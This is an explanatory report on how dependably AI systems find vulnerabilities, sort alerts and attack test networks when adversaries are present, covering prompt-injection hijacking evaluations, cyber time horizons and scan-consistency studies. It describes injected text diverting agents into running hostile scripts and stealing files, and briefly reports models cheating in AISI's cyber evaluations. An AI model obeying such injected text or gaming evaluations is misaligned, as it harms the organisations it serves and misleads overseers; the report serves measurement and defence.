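# How Reliably AI Systems Perform Security Tasks When Adversaries Are Present

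## What are the tasks, who are the adversaries, and what does reliable mean?

Computer security means finding weaknesses in software and networks, noticing when somebody exploits them, and repairing the damage. AI systems do a growing share of this work, and most of them run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Developers cater to this market. Anthropic, for example, lets cybersecurity organisations apply for Mythos, a version of its newest model with lighter restrictions than the public one (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

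Security differs from most other uses of AI because somebody wants the system to be wrong. Malware writers design files to get past detectors, whereas a translation program encounters difficult sentences by accident. The distinction between capability and reliability therefore matters. Capability is what a system can do in at least some attempts, and reliability is how dependably it does so across repeated runs, changed conditions and hostile inputs.

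### The tasks

Security teams use AI mostly for six kinds of task. In each, a false positive is a harmless item reported as a threat, and a false negative is a missed threat, though these errors take different forms in different tasks.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | Source code or a finished program | A list of flaws, sometimes with a test that triggers each | A "flaw" that no attacker could use | A real flaw missing from the list |
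| Reviewing code changes | The lines a programmer wants to add or alter | Approval, or objections to particular lines | An objection that holds up a sound change | Approval of a change that opens a hole |
| Sorting alerts | Warnings from monitoring tools, with the logs behind them | A decision to close or escalate each one | Ordinary activity escalated as an intrusion | A real intrusion closed as harmless |
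| Analysing malware | A suspicious file, or a record of its behaviour | A verdict and a description of what the file does | A legitimate program labelled malicious | A malicious program labelled safe |
| Testing networks | Access to a network and permission to attack it within limits | An account of which weaknesses led where | A claimed break-in that never happened | A clean report on a network with a way in |
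| Writing patches | A flaw report and the code around it | Changed code | A "repair" to code that had no flaw | A patch that leaves the hole open |

Patches fit the scheme badly, because a patch can also close the hole and break the program.

Precision and recall summarize a system's errors. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real problems that it reports. If a program has 20 flaws and a scanner files 30 reports, 12 of them correct, its precision is 40% and its recall is 60%. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program, so testers usually use programs whose flaws they planted or already know.

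Precision, the share of escalated alerts that are real, falls when threats are rare. Suppose 10,000 alerts reach a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's logs and responds to intrusions, and ten of them concern real intrusions. A system that misclassifies 5% of each kind will escalate nine or ten of the real ones and about 500 of the others. Fewer than 2% of the alerts that analysts receive then concern real intrusions, even though the system classifies 95% of all alerts correctly.

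A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, which is enough for some security tasks, such as reviewing a code change in a single pass. Testing a network also requires software that runs commands and returns the results to the model. This software is called the scaffold. It passes the model's output to a command line or another tool, adds the result to the model's input, keeps notes, and repeats until the model gives a final answer or the budget runs out. A model that works through many steps this way, with tools, is called an agent. The scaffold can change the results a good deal, so a published failure rate describes a model and a scaffold together. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a single scaffold for each of their two sets of test tasks, and they warn that other scaffolds could produce qualitatively different reliability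 profiles.

### How an adversary gets in

An organisation's attackers write part of the evidence its defenders examine. An intruder who tries to log in chooses the user names that those attempts leave in the logs. An outside contributor writes both the code and its comments. A malware author controls every byte of the sample.

An adversary can use this position to mislead, for instance by giving a malicious process an ordinary name. The adversary can also try prompt injection, which means putting text into material that an AI will process so that the AI treats the text as an instruction. *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 survey of how researchers evaluate agents, puts both under one heading, grouping older attacks that alter an input to cause a misclassification with prompt injection, which it treats as a newer threat specific to agents.

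*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and a careless program runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the field's contents separate from the command so that the database never executes them. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the operator's instructions and a stranger's file. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He advises designers to limit the damage instead, and he likes the rule that a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party.

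That rule is hard to follow in security work. An alert sorter has to read text written by strangers, and it is only useful if its verdicts affect how alerts are handled. Even with no other tools, it can still close an alert, which may be all the intruder wants.

When an AI tests a network's security, it becomes the intruder, with permission, and the adversary is whoever defends the network. Staff may cancel a stolen password partway through the test, or may have set up a decoy server that looks valuable but leads nowhere. An agent may plan its tenth step around something it found in its second, and the defender may have changed it by then. The defender also controls the machines whose responses the agent relies on, and can therefore use prompt injection too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the more general point that planning over many steps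 and connecting to outside tools give attackers openings they wouldn't have against a model alone.

An adversary who fails can also keep trying until an attack succeeds, because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured this effect in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). It tested agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024 that is now several generations old. The agents did simulated office work that contained injected text meant to divert them to five malicious tasks, including running a hostile script and stealing files. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt, and 80% when the testers made 25 attempts at each task.

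The danger of each route depends on the adversary's aims and knowledge. According to the OECD's summary, a 2025 taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST classifies attackers by the property they want to violate (availability, integrity or privacy), their capabilities and access, and their knowledge of how the system learns. Getting malware labelled safe is an attack on integrity, while flooding an alert sorter with plausible false alarms so that the real alert waits in a queue is an attack on availability. The second attack may succeed even if the sorter classifies every alert correctly.

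### Random failures and chosen failures

Suppose two malware detectors each miss 5% of harmful files. The first fails at random, so any harmful file has a 5% chance of getting through on each scan, whatever it contains. The second always misses one kind of harmful file, which makes up 5% of the test collection, and catches everything else. On a test of 1,000 harmful files, both will miss about 50, so they would look equally good in a table of results.

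An attacker would do better against the second detector. Against the first, each success takes twenty attempts on average, nineteen of which set off an alarm. Against the second, an attacker searching blindly also needs about twenty attempts to find a file that gets through, but after that every file of the same kind gets through, so the detector's failure rate against that attacker becomes 100%.

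The obvious remedy also works on only one of them. Scan each file three times and take the majority verdict, and the first detector's miss rate drops from 5% to about 0.7%, assuming the scans fail independently. The second detector gives the same wrong answer three times. (Random failure is still no comfort where attempts are free. At 5% per attempt, an attacker has a better than even chance of at least one success by the fourteenth.)

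Real systems fall somewhere between the two, and published figures give some idea where. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports tests by the security company Gray Swan, whose automated attacker made 200 prompt injection attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning on and no added injection detector, failed in 0.3% of attempts, or roughly 24 out of 8,000. If every scenario had been equally likely to produce a failure, about 18 of the 40 should have had at least one, but only 7 did. Failures were therefore clustered, and an attacker who learned which scenarios were weak would do much better than 0.3%. CAISI's result follows the same pattern. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on every try, the success rate after 25 tries would have been practically 100%, but it was 80%.

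Tests by CAISI give more direct evidence that the choice of input matters. CAISI hijacked the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents 11% of the time with the strongest attack already in the public test suite. The testers then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for that model, using one set of tasks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, though the model had not changed.

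Anthropic reasonably objects that tests like Gray Swan's favor the attacker, who trains on the same scenarios used for scoring and gets hundreds of tries. A real attacker usually does not know the target's set-up, and every failed attempt risks detection. This objection is strongest where attempts leave traces, as in a SOC's logs. It seems weaker for malware and code review, where an attacker may be able to rent the same model and practice in private. CAISI's new attacks, built in one simulated workplace, also worked in three others, so the practice set-up need not match the target exactly.

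For the same reason, higher accuracy alone may not make a system reliable against an opponent. In *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, a 2026 blog post about their paper, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan set the bar for unsupervised work in high-stakes settings at 99.9% to 99.999%. That bar is sensible for accidents, but it is enough against an opponent only if the remaining failures are hard to find, even when they are just 0.001% of cases. An opponent who finds one input that works can send it again.

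### The four parts of reliability

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. This definition requires a known distribution of demands on the system. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that AI agents have no such distribution, because they meet open-ended tasks in changing surroundings. Security adds a further difficulty, because an adversary chooses some of the demands. Rabanser and colleagues instead split reliability into four measurable parts, drawn from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people.

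**Consistency** is whether the system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. The Princeton score for outcome consistency is $(2p-1)^2$, averaged over tasks, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. A model that reviews the same file five times and reports a serious flaw in three of the reviews scores 0.04 on that task, close to the minimum of 0. The Princeton group also scores whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.

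A scanner that overlooks the same flaw in all five runs scores a perfect 1 for consistency. The Princeton group has a good reason for scoring it this way, because people can study a fixed set of failures and build guardrails around it, which they can't do if the failures change from run to run. But the second malware detector above was also perfectly consistent, and when there is an adversary, a fixed weakness helps whichever side identifies it first.

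**Robustness** is how well performance holds up when conditions change. Suppose a software update renames some fields in a log, and an alert sorter's accuracy falls from 90% to 72%. Its robustness score is the new accuracy divided by the old, here 0.8, capped at 1. The group applies the same ratio to faults, such as a tool timing out, and to instructions reworded without changing their meaning.

**Predictability** is whether users can tell from the system's stated confidence when it will fail. The paper gives the example of a code reviewer whose team blocks any change that it flags with more than 85% confidence. The reviewer is poorly calibrated, as its 90%-confidence warnings are right 55% of the time, and the team blocks dozens of sound changes. A reviewer can also fail at discrimination. If it gives every warning about 70% confidence, whether or not the bug is real, the team can't tell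 which warnings to check first. The overall score penalises both faults.

**Safety**, as the group narrowly defines it, is how often the system breaks its operating rules and how much harm follows. For an agent testing a network, the rules would include staying on the machines the client agreed to. The score is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. An agent that knocks out a vital server in 2% of runs (severity 1.0) and one that harmlessly touches a forbidden machine in 8% (severity 0.25) both score 0.98, so it helps to look at the rate and severity separately. The group leaves safety out of its overall reliability average so that good ordinary behaviour cannot hide a rare disaster.

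The group applied these measures to 15 models released between 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy. The tests covered only natural variation and accidental faults, with no attacker. The group left adversaries to future work but noted that prompt injection affects all four parts: an agent under attack may behave differently from one run to the next, follow malicious input, fail to notice that anything is wrong, and do serious harm.

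Unreliable behaviour can be a security hole even without an attack. In a letter to CAISI, *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests. Because the agent enforces its policy inconsistently, a customer can get round the policy by asking again.

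Other writers have extended the list. *Defining AI Agents* adds resistance to deliberate attack as a separate kind of robustness. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps the four parts and adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes withstanding an attack, detecting it and recovering from it in an agent's resilience. For an alert sorter, recovery would mean that someone can find and reopen the alerts it closed while an intruder was feeding it text.

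## How far does success in one run fall short of success in every run?

Most published success rates are averages over single attempts, and a security team can rarely use them as they stand. An intruder may need only one success in ten attempts, while a team that relies on an alert sorter may need ten correct decisions out of ten. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

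$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds in 70% of runs has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs (pass@5, or $1-0.3^5$) and a 16.8% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5, or $0.7^5$). To have a 90% chance of succeeding in all five, it would need to succeed in about 98% of runs.

These formulas work for repeated runs of one task, but applying them to a benchmark's average score can give badly wrong results. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on every task in one benchmark, while in another it always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest. It scores 50% on both. On the first, pass^5 is 3% and pass@5 is 97%. On the second, both are 50%, because each task has the same result on every run.

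In general, putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formulas gives the lowest pass^k and the highest pass@k possible for that average. The true values depend on how success rates vary across tasks, so testers need to run each task several times and publish more than the mean.

### The Princeton results

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with each of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks came from two benchmarks, neither of which contains security tasks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the group used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

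Where the models allowed it, the group turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its next word. Some variation remains, from sources such as rounding differences and server load. The group also repeated the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with tool and login failures injected at a 20% rate, and with altered data formats. It then calculated twelve metrics from the results: four for consistency, three for robustness, three for predictability and two for safety.

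Reliability improved far less than accuracy overall, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The agents handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions. Their stated confidence came to match their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA it became no more useful for predicting which tasks they would solve. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

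Newer models have not changed the trend much. The *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the Princeton group's public results page, covers GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from 2026. Each was noticeably more accurate than its predecessors, but reliability did not improve nearly as fast. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The group has also corrected its consistency formula, which had scored any task with mixed results as zero, and closed three ways agents could reach GAIA's answers.

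The tracker's figures allow a rough estimate of pass^5. Its most accurate agent succeeds 80.0% of the time and scores 0.85 for outcome consistency. If both figures come from the same five runs, this agent had mixed results on 16% to 23% of tasks. Its pass^5 must then be between about 61% and 75%, and its pass@5 between 85% and 99%. If every run had an independent 80% chance of success, pass^5 would be 33% and pass@5 would be 99.97%. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time is therefore substantial, but much smaller than the average alone would suggest, because the failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

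Pass^k can rise quickly even if the Princeton reliability score rises slowly, so the trend in that score is not necessarily bad news for defenders. The score's consistency measure counts repeated failure as highly as repeated success. As a result, the tracker's least accurate agent, which succeeds only 16.7% of the time, still scores 0.80 for outcome consistency. An agent that went from failing every run to passing every run would gain nothing on this measure, although its pass^5 would rise from 0% to 100%.

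### Time horizons for security tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks progress on security tasks at fixed levels of reliability by estimating time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. The 50% horizon is longer because models tend to fail more often on longer tasks.

AISI runs each model on tasks of different lengths, where a task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. It then fits a curve of success rate against task length, and the model's horizon is the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. The tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting a weakness. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. With 2.5 million tokens per task, it estimated the 80% horizon of Claude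 Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) at 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 50% and 80% horizons were both doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the 80% horizon's doubling time to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both tested that spring, were then well above the trend. A separate study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, summarised in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex (both February 2026) had 50% horizons of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens.

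Reliability depends heavily on the token budget. AISI's July 2026 update, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made the trend about 60% steeper for models released over the previous year. An organisation that caps spending per task may therefore get a much less reliable system than the headline results indicate, even with the same model.

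The 14-hour figure is somewhat doubtful because AISI gave the length of its longest task as 12 hours and had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five in every attempt, and did so on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without a limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI can no longer use the suite to find the task length at which the best models become unreliable, and none of the posts it listed through October 2026 announces a newer estimate. In July, AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so models may have achieved some of the recorded successes without doing the work that the task was meant to test.

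Even a well-measured 80% horizon does not determine pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. The 80% is an average over tasks of a certain length. The model might have an 80% chance on each task, which gives a pass^5 of 33%, or it might always solve four-fifths of the tasks and always fail the rest, which gives a pass^5 of 80%.

The horizons show that models could do a task reliably fairly soon after they could do it some of the time. If the 50% and 80% horizons both double every eight months, the ratio between them stays the same, and so does the wait between the first model that can do a given task half the time and the first that can do it four times in five. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from AISI that, with large budgets, newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably.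 But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a team that upgrades its model may find that the new one fails at a task the old one handled.

I would expect these results to carry over better to attack than to defence.

In McFadyen and colleagues' cyber tests, the model received automatic feedback on whether it had completed the task, so a single run could include several wrong answers before the right one. An attacker also gets this feedback, because a break-in either works or doesn't, but a system that sorts security alerts gets none when it closes an alert about a real intrusion.

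### One hundred attempts at the same target

Horizons combine many tasks with a few runs of each, whereas *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), by independent researcher Galip Erdem, uses many runs of one task. In March 2026, four models each made 100 attempts to break into the same deliberately weak machine. Earlier studies of this kind had typically used between one and ten runs per model. The machine offered three vulnerable services, and a run counted as a full success only if the agent breached all three.

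The last two columns below apply the formulas to the full-success rates.

| Model | Runs that breached all three services | Runs that breached at least one | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 92 | over 99.9% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 69 | runs not independent | runs not independent |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 100 | 98% | 6% |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 79 | 76% | 0.1% |

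Claude Sonnet 4 failed 39 of its 100 runs, all because Anthropic's servers were overloaded and returned errors. The other 61 runs succeeded. Erdem classified the errors as safety refusals in an earlier draft, but corrected this after checking the logs. An outage is still a failure for someone who depends on a hosted model. Outages affect neighbouring runs together, so the formulas handle them poorly and an immediate retry will probably fail too.

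Among the other models, the small qwen model marked the job finished too early in 52 runs. GPT-4o-mini did so in 21 runs and used up its 25 steps in another 23 runs. Gemini stopped early in 8 runs and ran out of steps in 7.

The ranking also depends on what counts as success. GPT-4o-mini breached at least one service in every run, so it was the most dependable of the four for an intruder who needs only one way in. But a client who pays for a penetration test wants to know every weakness, and GPT-4o-mini gave a complete result only 56% of the time.

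These rates are weak evidence about current systems. The models were small or old, nobody defended the machine, and the scaffold pushed agents onward when they got stuck. Claude ran with a higher randomness setting than the other models. Much stronger models have since shown both patterns on far harder targets: AISI saw Mythos Preview complete a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, solved a harder one in all 12 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved that harder network. Even a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 attempts about one time in twenty.

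### Who can afford a failed run?

Pass@k is the relevant measure for an attacker who can retry, and pass^k is the relevant measure for a defender who must catch every intrusion. The difference is large even when the defender's system is much better than the attacker's. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A defender with a 95% chance of detecting each intrusion has only a 36% chance of catching all 20.

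This comparison assumes that failure costs the attacker nothing. Suppose instead that each failed attempt has a probability $q$ of exposing the attacker, which ends the campaign, and that the attacker otherwise keeps trying. The chance of eventual success is then

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}$$

With $p$ at 10%, an attacker who is never noticed will eventually succeed. If 10% of failed attempts lead to exposure ($q$ = 10%), the chance of success falls to 53%, and if 50% do, it falls to 18%. If every failure leads to exposure, the attacker has only one chance to succeed, and the probability is 10%. Defenders can therefore remove most of the benefit of retrying without making any single attack harder. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the institute's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts as of July 2026.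 Repeated attempts on those networks correspond to $q = 0$.

Failed attempts may also teach the defender what to look for, if the next attempt resembles the last. Erdem gives this as a reason for defenders to care how consistently attacking models behave. Gemini's 100 runs followed 48 different sequences of attack phases and GPT-4o-mini's followed 98, so a detection rule based on one run would presumably have been more likely to match another run for Gemini than for GPT-4o-mini. Erdem did not test any detection rules.

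Long attacks can reverse the asymmetry, because the attacker may need to succeed at every step, a requirement similar to pass^k, while the defender may need to notice only one. An intruder who needs 32 steps and cannot repeat a failed one will complete the attack only 19% of the time, even with a 95% chance of success at each step. If a defender has a 20% chance of detecting each of ten steps, and those chances are independent, the chance of noticing at least one is 89%.

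Defenders can retry as well. A team searching its own code for flaws can run the search many times and keep every result, so pass@k is the right measure as long as someone can check the reports with little effort. Retrying has a greater downside when sorting alerts. Running a sorter five times and escalating every alert flagged in at least one run would sharply reduce random misses, but it could raise a 5% false-positive rate to 23%. With 10,000 alerts, almost all of them harmless, that means about 2,300 false alarms instead of 500.

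Retrying an attack can cost little. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and at $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

Making many short attempts doesn't help if each one is too short to succeed. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget helped most on question-and-answer tasks and least on tasks such as programming, where each step builds on the state that earlier steps left behind. Breaking into a network also requires steps that build on each other. AISI reports that no model succeeded on its 32-step simulation of a company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. Six attempts of 5 million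 tokens each would therefore all have failed, despite using 30 million in total.

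## Does an AI find the same vulnerabilities twice, and are its reports right?

The value of scanning the same code more than once depends on how many new flaws the later runs find and how many of the reports are real. In 2026, several research groups measured one or both of these on code that nobody had altered to mislead the model.

### Same code, different findings

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten scans of the same version of Pillow, a Python image library. All ten used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, with identical settings. Each scan produced between 125 and 147 findings, but many of the findings differed between scans. Together, the scans produced 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. A typical scan contained about 55% of the 243, and five scans together contained 86% on average. Some findings may have been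 false alarms, so the share of real flaws that five scans find may differ from 86%.

A model's overall detection rate can stay steady even when its individual results vary. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the source code of four WordPress plugins, each with a known flaw, using five prompts three times each. Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model, found the flaw in 35% of attempts in each of the three rounds, but its results varied between rounds for half of the 20 combinations of plugin and prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same result all three times for 95% of combinations, but many of those results were misses. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) had the highest detection rate, 63%, and was consistent on 75% of combinations.

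Telling the models which type of flaw to look for generally helped, but more elaborate prompts made little difference. In one plugin, no model found the flaw in any of 90 attempts, so more runs would probably not have found it either.

Some kinds of finding recur much more often than others. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on ten small JavaScript programs, with five runs for each of five combinations of model and reasoning effort. The reference list was 44 findings from a static analyser, a conventional program that checks source code by fixed rules without running it. Snyk, which employs the researchers, sells the analyser. Of the models' findings that matched the list, 134 of 158 (85%) appeared in all five runs. Only 22 of the 161 other findings (14%) did, and 80 appeared just once.

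A finding can recur in every run and still be wrong, so a team can't rely on recurrence to decide which findings to keep. In one program from the same benchmark, all 25 model runs wrongly reported an SQL injection in a function that only writes the query to a log and never sends it to a database. In another, all 25 reported an SQL injection that Snyk's analyser had missed and that Tal and colleagues think is probably real.

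The gap between 85% and 14% may also be partly due to how findings were counted. A finding matched the reference list if it named the right type of flaw, even in the wrong file, but an unmatched finding counted as recurring only if it named the same file and line. If a model reported the same unmatched problem two lines further down, it would have counted as a new finding.

The more expensive set-up gave less consistent results here. Opus 4.7 at maximum effort cost 5.7 times as much per session as Opus 4.6 at medium effort, but only 74% of its matched findings appeared in every run, compared with 100% for Opus 4.6.

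The same instability appears with larger programs and newer models. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and scaffold twice each on a program in commercial use. Its flaws were not public at the time, so the models could not have memorised published reports of them. Of the confirmed flaws that either run of a combination found, both runs found 35% to 83%, depending on the combination. A single run therefore found, on average, about 68% to 91% of what the two runs found together. These higher figures overstate the consistency, because the average would be 50% even if the two runs had no flaws in common.

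Different models also found different flaws. Together, the 48 runs found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best model, GLM-5.3, found 160 of them in its two runs, and 38 flaws were each found by only one of the 24 combinations.

The scaffold helped weak models most. With a detailed prompt and a map of which functions call which, the small model Gemma-4-31B went from 13 to 25.5 confirmed flaws per run. GPT-5.5 stayed at 80 with the same help, but its share of false reports fell from 10.0% to 5.3%.

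### Why misses come in streaks

A scan that reports no flaws is reassuring only if the model would probably have found any that were there. Researchers at AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability scanning, studied missed vulnerabilities in *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML. They ran 50 models ten times on each of 50 publicly known vulnerabilities, for a total of 25,000 trials. They chose vulnerabilities that models detected in some runs and missed in others, so the sample excludes flaws that models always or never find.

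The number of detections in ten runs varied considerably more than it would if every run had the same independent chance of success, like a coin toss. Statisticians call this overdispersion. Cases where a model found a vulnerability nearly every time, or hardly ever, were more common than expected from the model's overall performance and the vulnerability's overall difficulty.

The researchers described this with a beta-binomial distribution. It assumes that each pairing of a model with a vulnerability has its own hidden detection rate, scattered around the expected one, and that each run independently finds the vulnerability with that hidden probability. The concentration, κ, sets how closely the hidden rates cluster around the expected rate. They are almost identical when κ is large, and nearly all are close to 0% or 100% when it is very small. The researchers estimated κ at about 6.8,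 which puts roughly two-thirds of the hidden rates between 32% and 68% when the expected rate is 50%.

AISLE's follow-up gives an explicit formula. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, set the two parameters of the beta distribution to $\kappa p$ and $\kappa(1-p)$, where $p$ is the expected detection rate, so κ is their sum. (They describe a smaller κ as meaning less agreement between runs, but their formula implies more.) If the earlier paper used the same convention, the chance of $n$ misses in a row is

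$$\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{\kappa(1-p)+i}{\kappa+i}$$

For five runs with $p$ = 50% and κ = 6.8, this gives

$$\frac{3.4}{6.8}\times\frac{4.4}{7.8}\times\frac{5.4}{8.8}\times\frac{6.4}{9.8}\times\frac{7.4}{10.8}\approx 7.7\%$$

Five independent runs, each with a 50% chance of finding a vulnerability, would all miss it only 3.1% of the time. The gap widens with more runs, and the chance of ten misses in a row is 1.8%, rather than the 0.1% expected from independent runs.

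Although the runs do not influence one another, five misses are evidence that this vulnerability is hard for the model to detect, so the estimated chance that a sixth run will detect it falls from 50% to 29%. A team that treats each clean scan as independent evidence will become confident too quickly that the code is safe.

Using several models helps, because a flaw that one model often misses may be easy for another to detect. On AISLE's 50 vulnerabilities, the strongest model would find 26.7 on average in a single pass. To have at least an 80% chance of finding 45 of the 50, a team would need to spend $41 on repeated scans with that model, but less than $1 on scans with a mixture of cheap models.

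The saving is probably much smaller on ordinary code. That set contained only vulnerabilities that models sometimes detect, so enough varied attempts will find nearly all of them. HoF-Bench, which did not filter for unstable detection, contains 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's own system had discovered in real software. Simecek and colleagues ran ten small models on each of them four times, with and without background notes on the code. When a model found a vulnerability at all, it missed it in at least one of the four passes 62% of the time. Four passes with the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 vulnerabilities for $128, while twelve passes spread over three cheaper models found 70 for $66. The mixture cost about half as much, compared with a fortieth on the earlier set.

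Even with the background notes, all ten models missed the same 11 of the 95 vulnerabilities in all four passes. Nine of those were in C programs, where the evidence for a flaw often lies in other files. The task was easier than real scanning because the models were given the files to examine.

AISLE has a commercial interest in showing that a well-designed system of cheap models can compete with an expensive one, and it built HoF-Bench from its own discoveries. But Galea Curmi and Wilde, who don't work for AISLE, also found that models complement one another.

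### Flagging code that has already been fixed

Testers can check whether a model tells safe code from unsafe code by showing it a vulnerable function and, separately, the same function after programmers have fixed it. The model passes only if it flags the first and clears the second, so a model that flags everything fails even though it misses no flaws. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) gave such pairs of C and C++ functions to 68 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3. Each model judged each function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

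The table gives results for 1,000 pairs, with two imaginary scanners for comparison. F1 is a common benchmark score that combines precision and recall.

| Scanner | Flagged the vulnerable version | Flagged the patched version | Right on both | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 78% | 57% | 25% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 55% | 18% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 84% | 11% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 51% | 45% | 10% | 0.52 |
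| Flags every function | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 in the table, at 0.672 to Grok's 0.667, but it flags nearly every function, and a scanner that flags every function would also get 0.667. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 correlated strongly (0.86) with how often a model flagged both versions of a function, but only weakly (0.16) with how often it was right about both. A model can therefore rank higher on a conventional leaderboard by flagging more functions, without getting better at recognising flaws.

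The share of pairs that a model gets right can also be misleading, because flipping a coin does as well as Grok on this measure and better than 65 of the 68 models. But the coin also gets both versions wrong in a quarter of pairs, compared with 4% for Grok and 2% for Opus. A scanner that flags each function with probability $p$, regardless of its code, will be right on both versions with probability $p(1-p)$ and wrong on both with the same probability. Subtracting the share of pairs it gets wrong on both versions from the share it gets right on both therefore gives an expected score of zero for any scanner that ignores the code. This net score was 22 points for Grok, 16 for Opus and 9 for GPT-5.2, so all three can tell the versions apart to some extent, but not well. For 37 of the 68 models, the score was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

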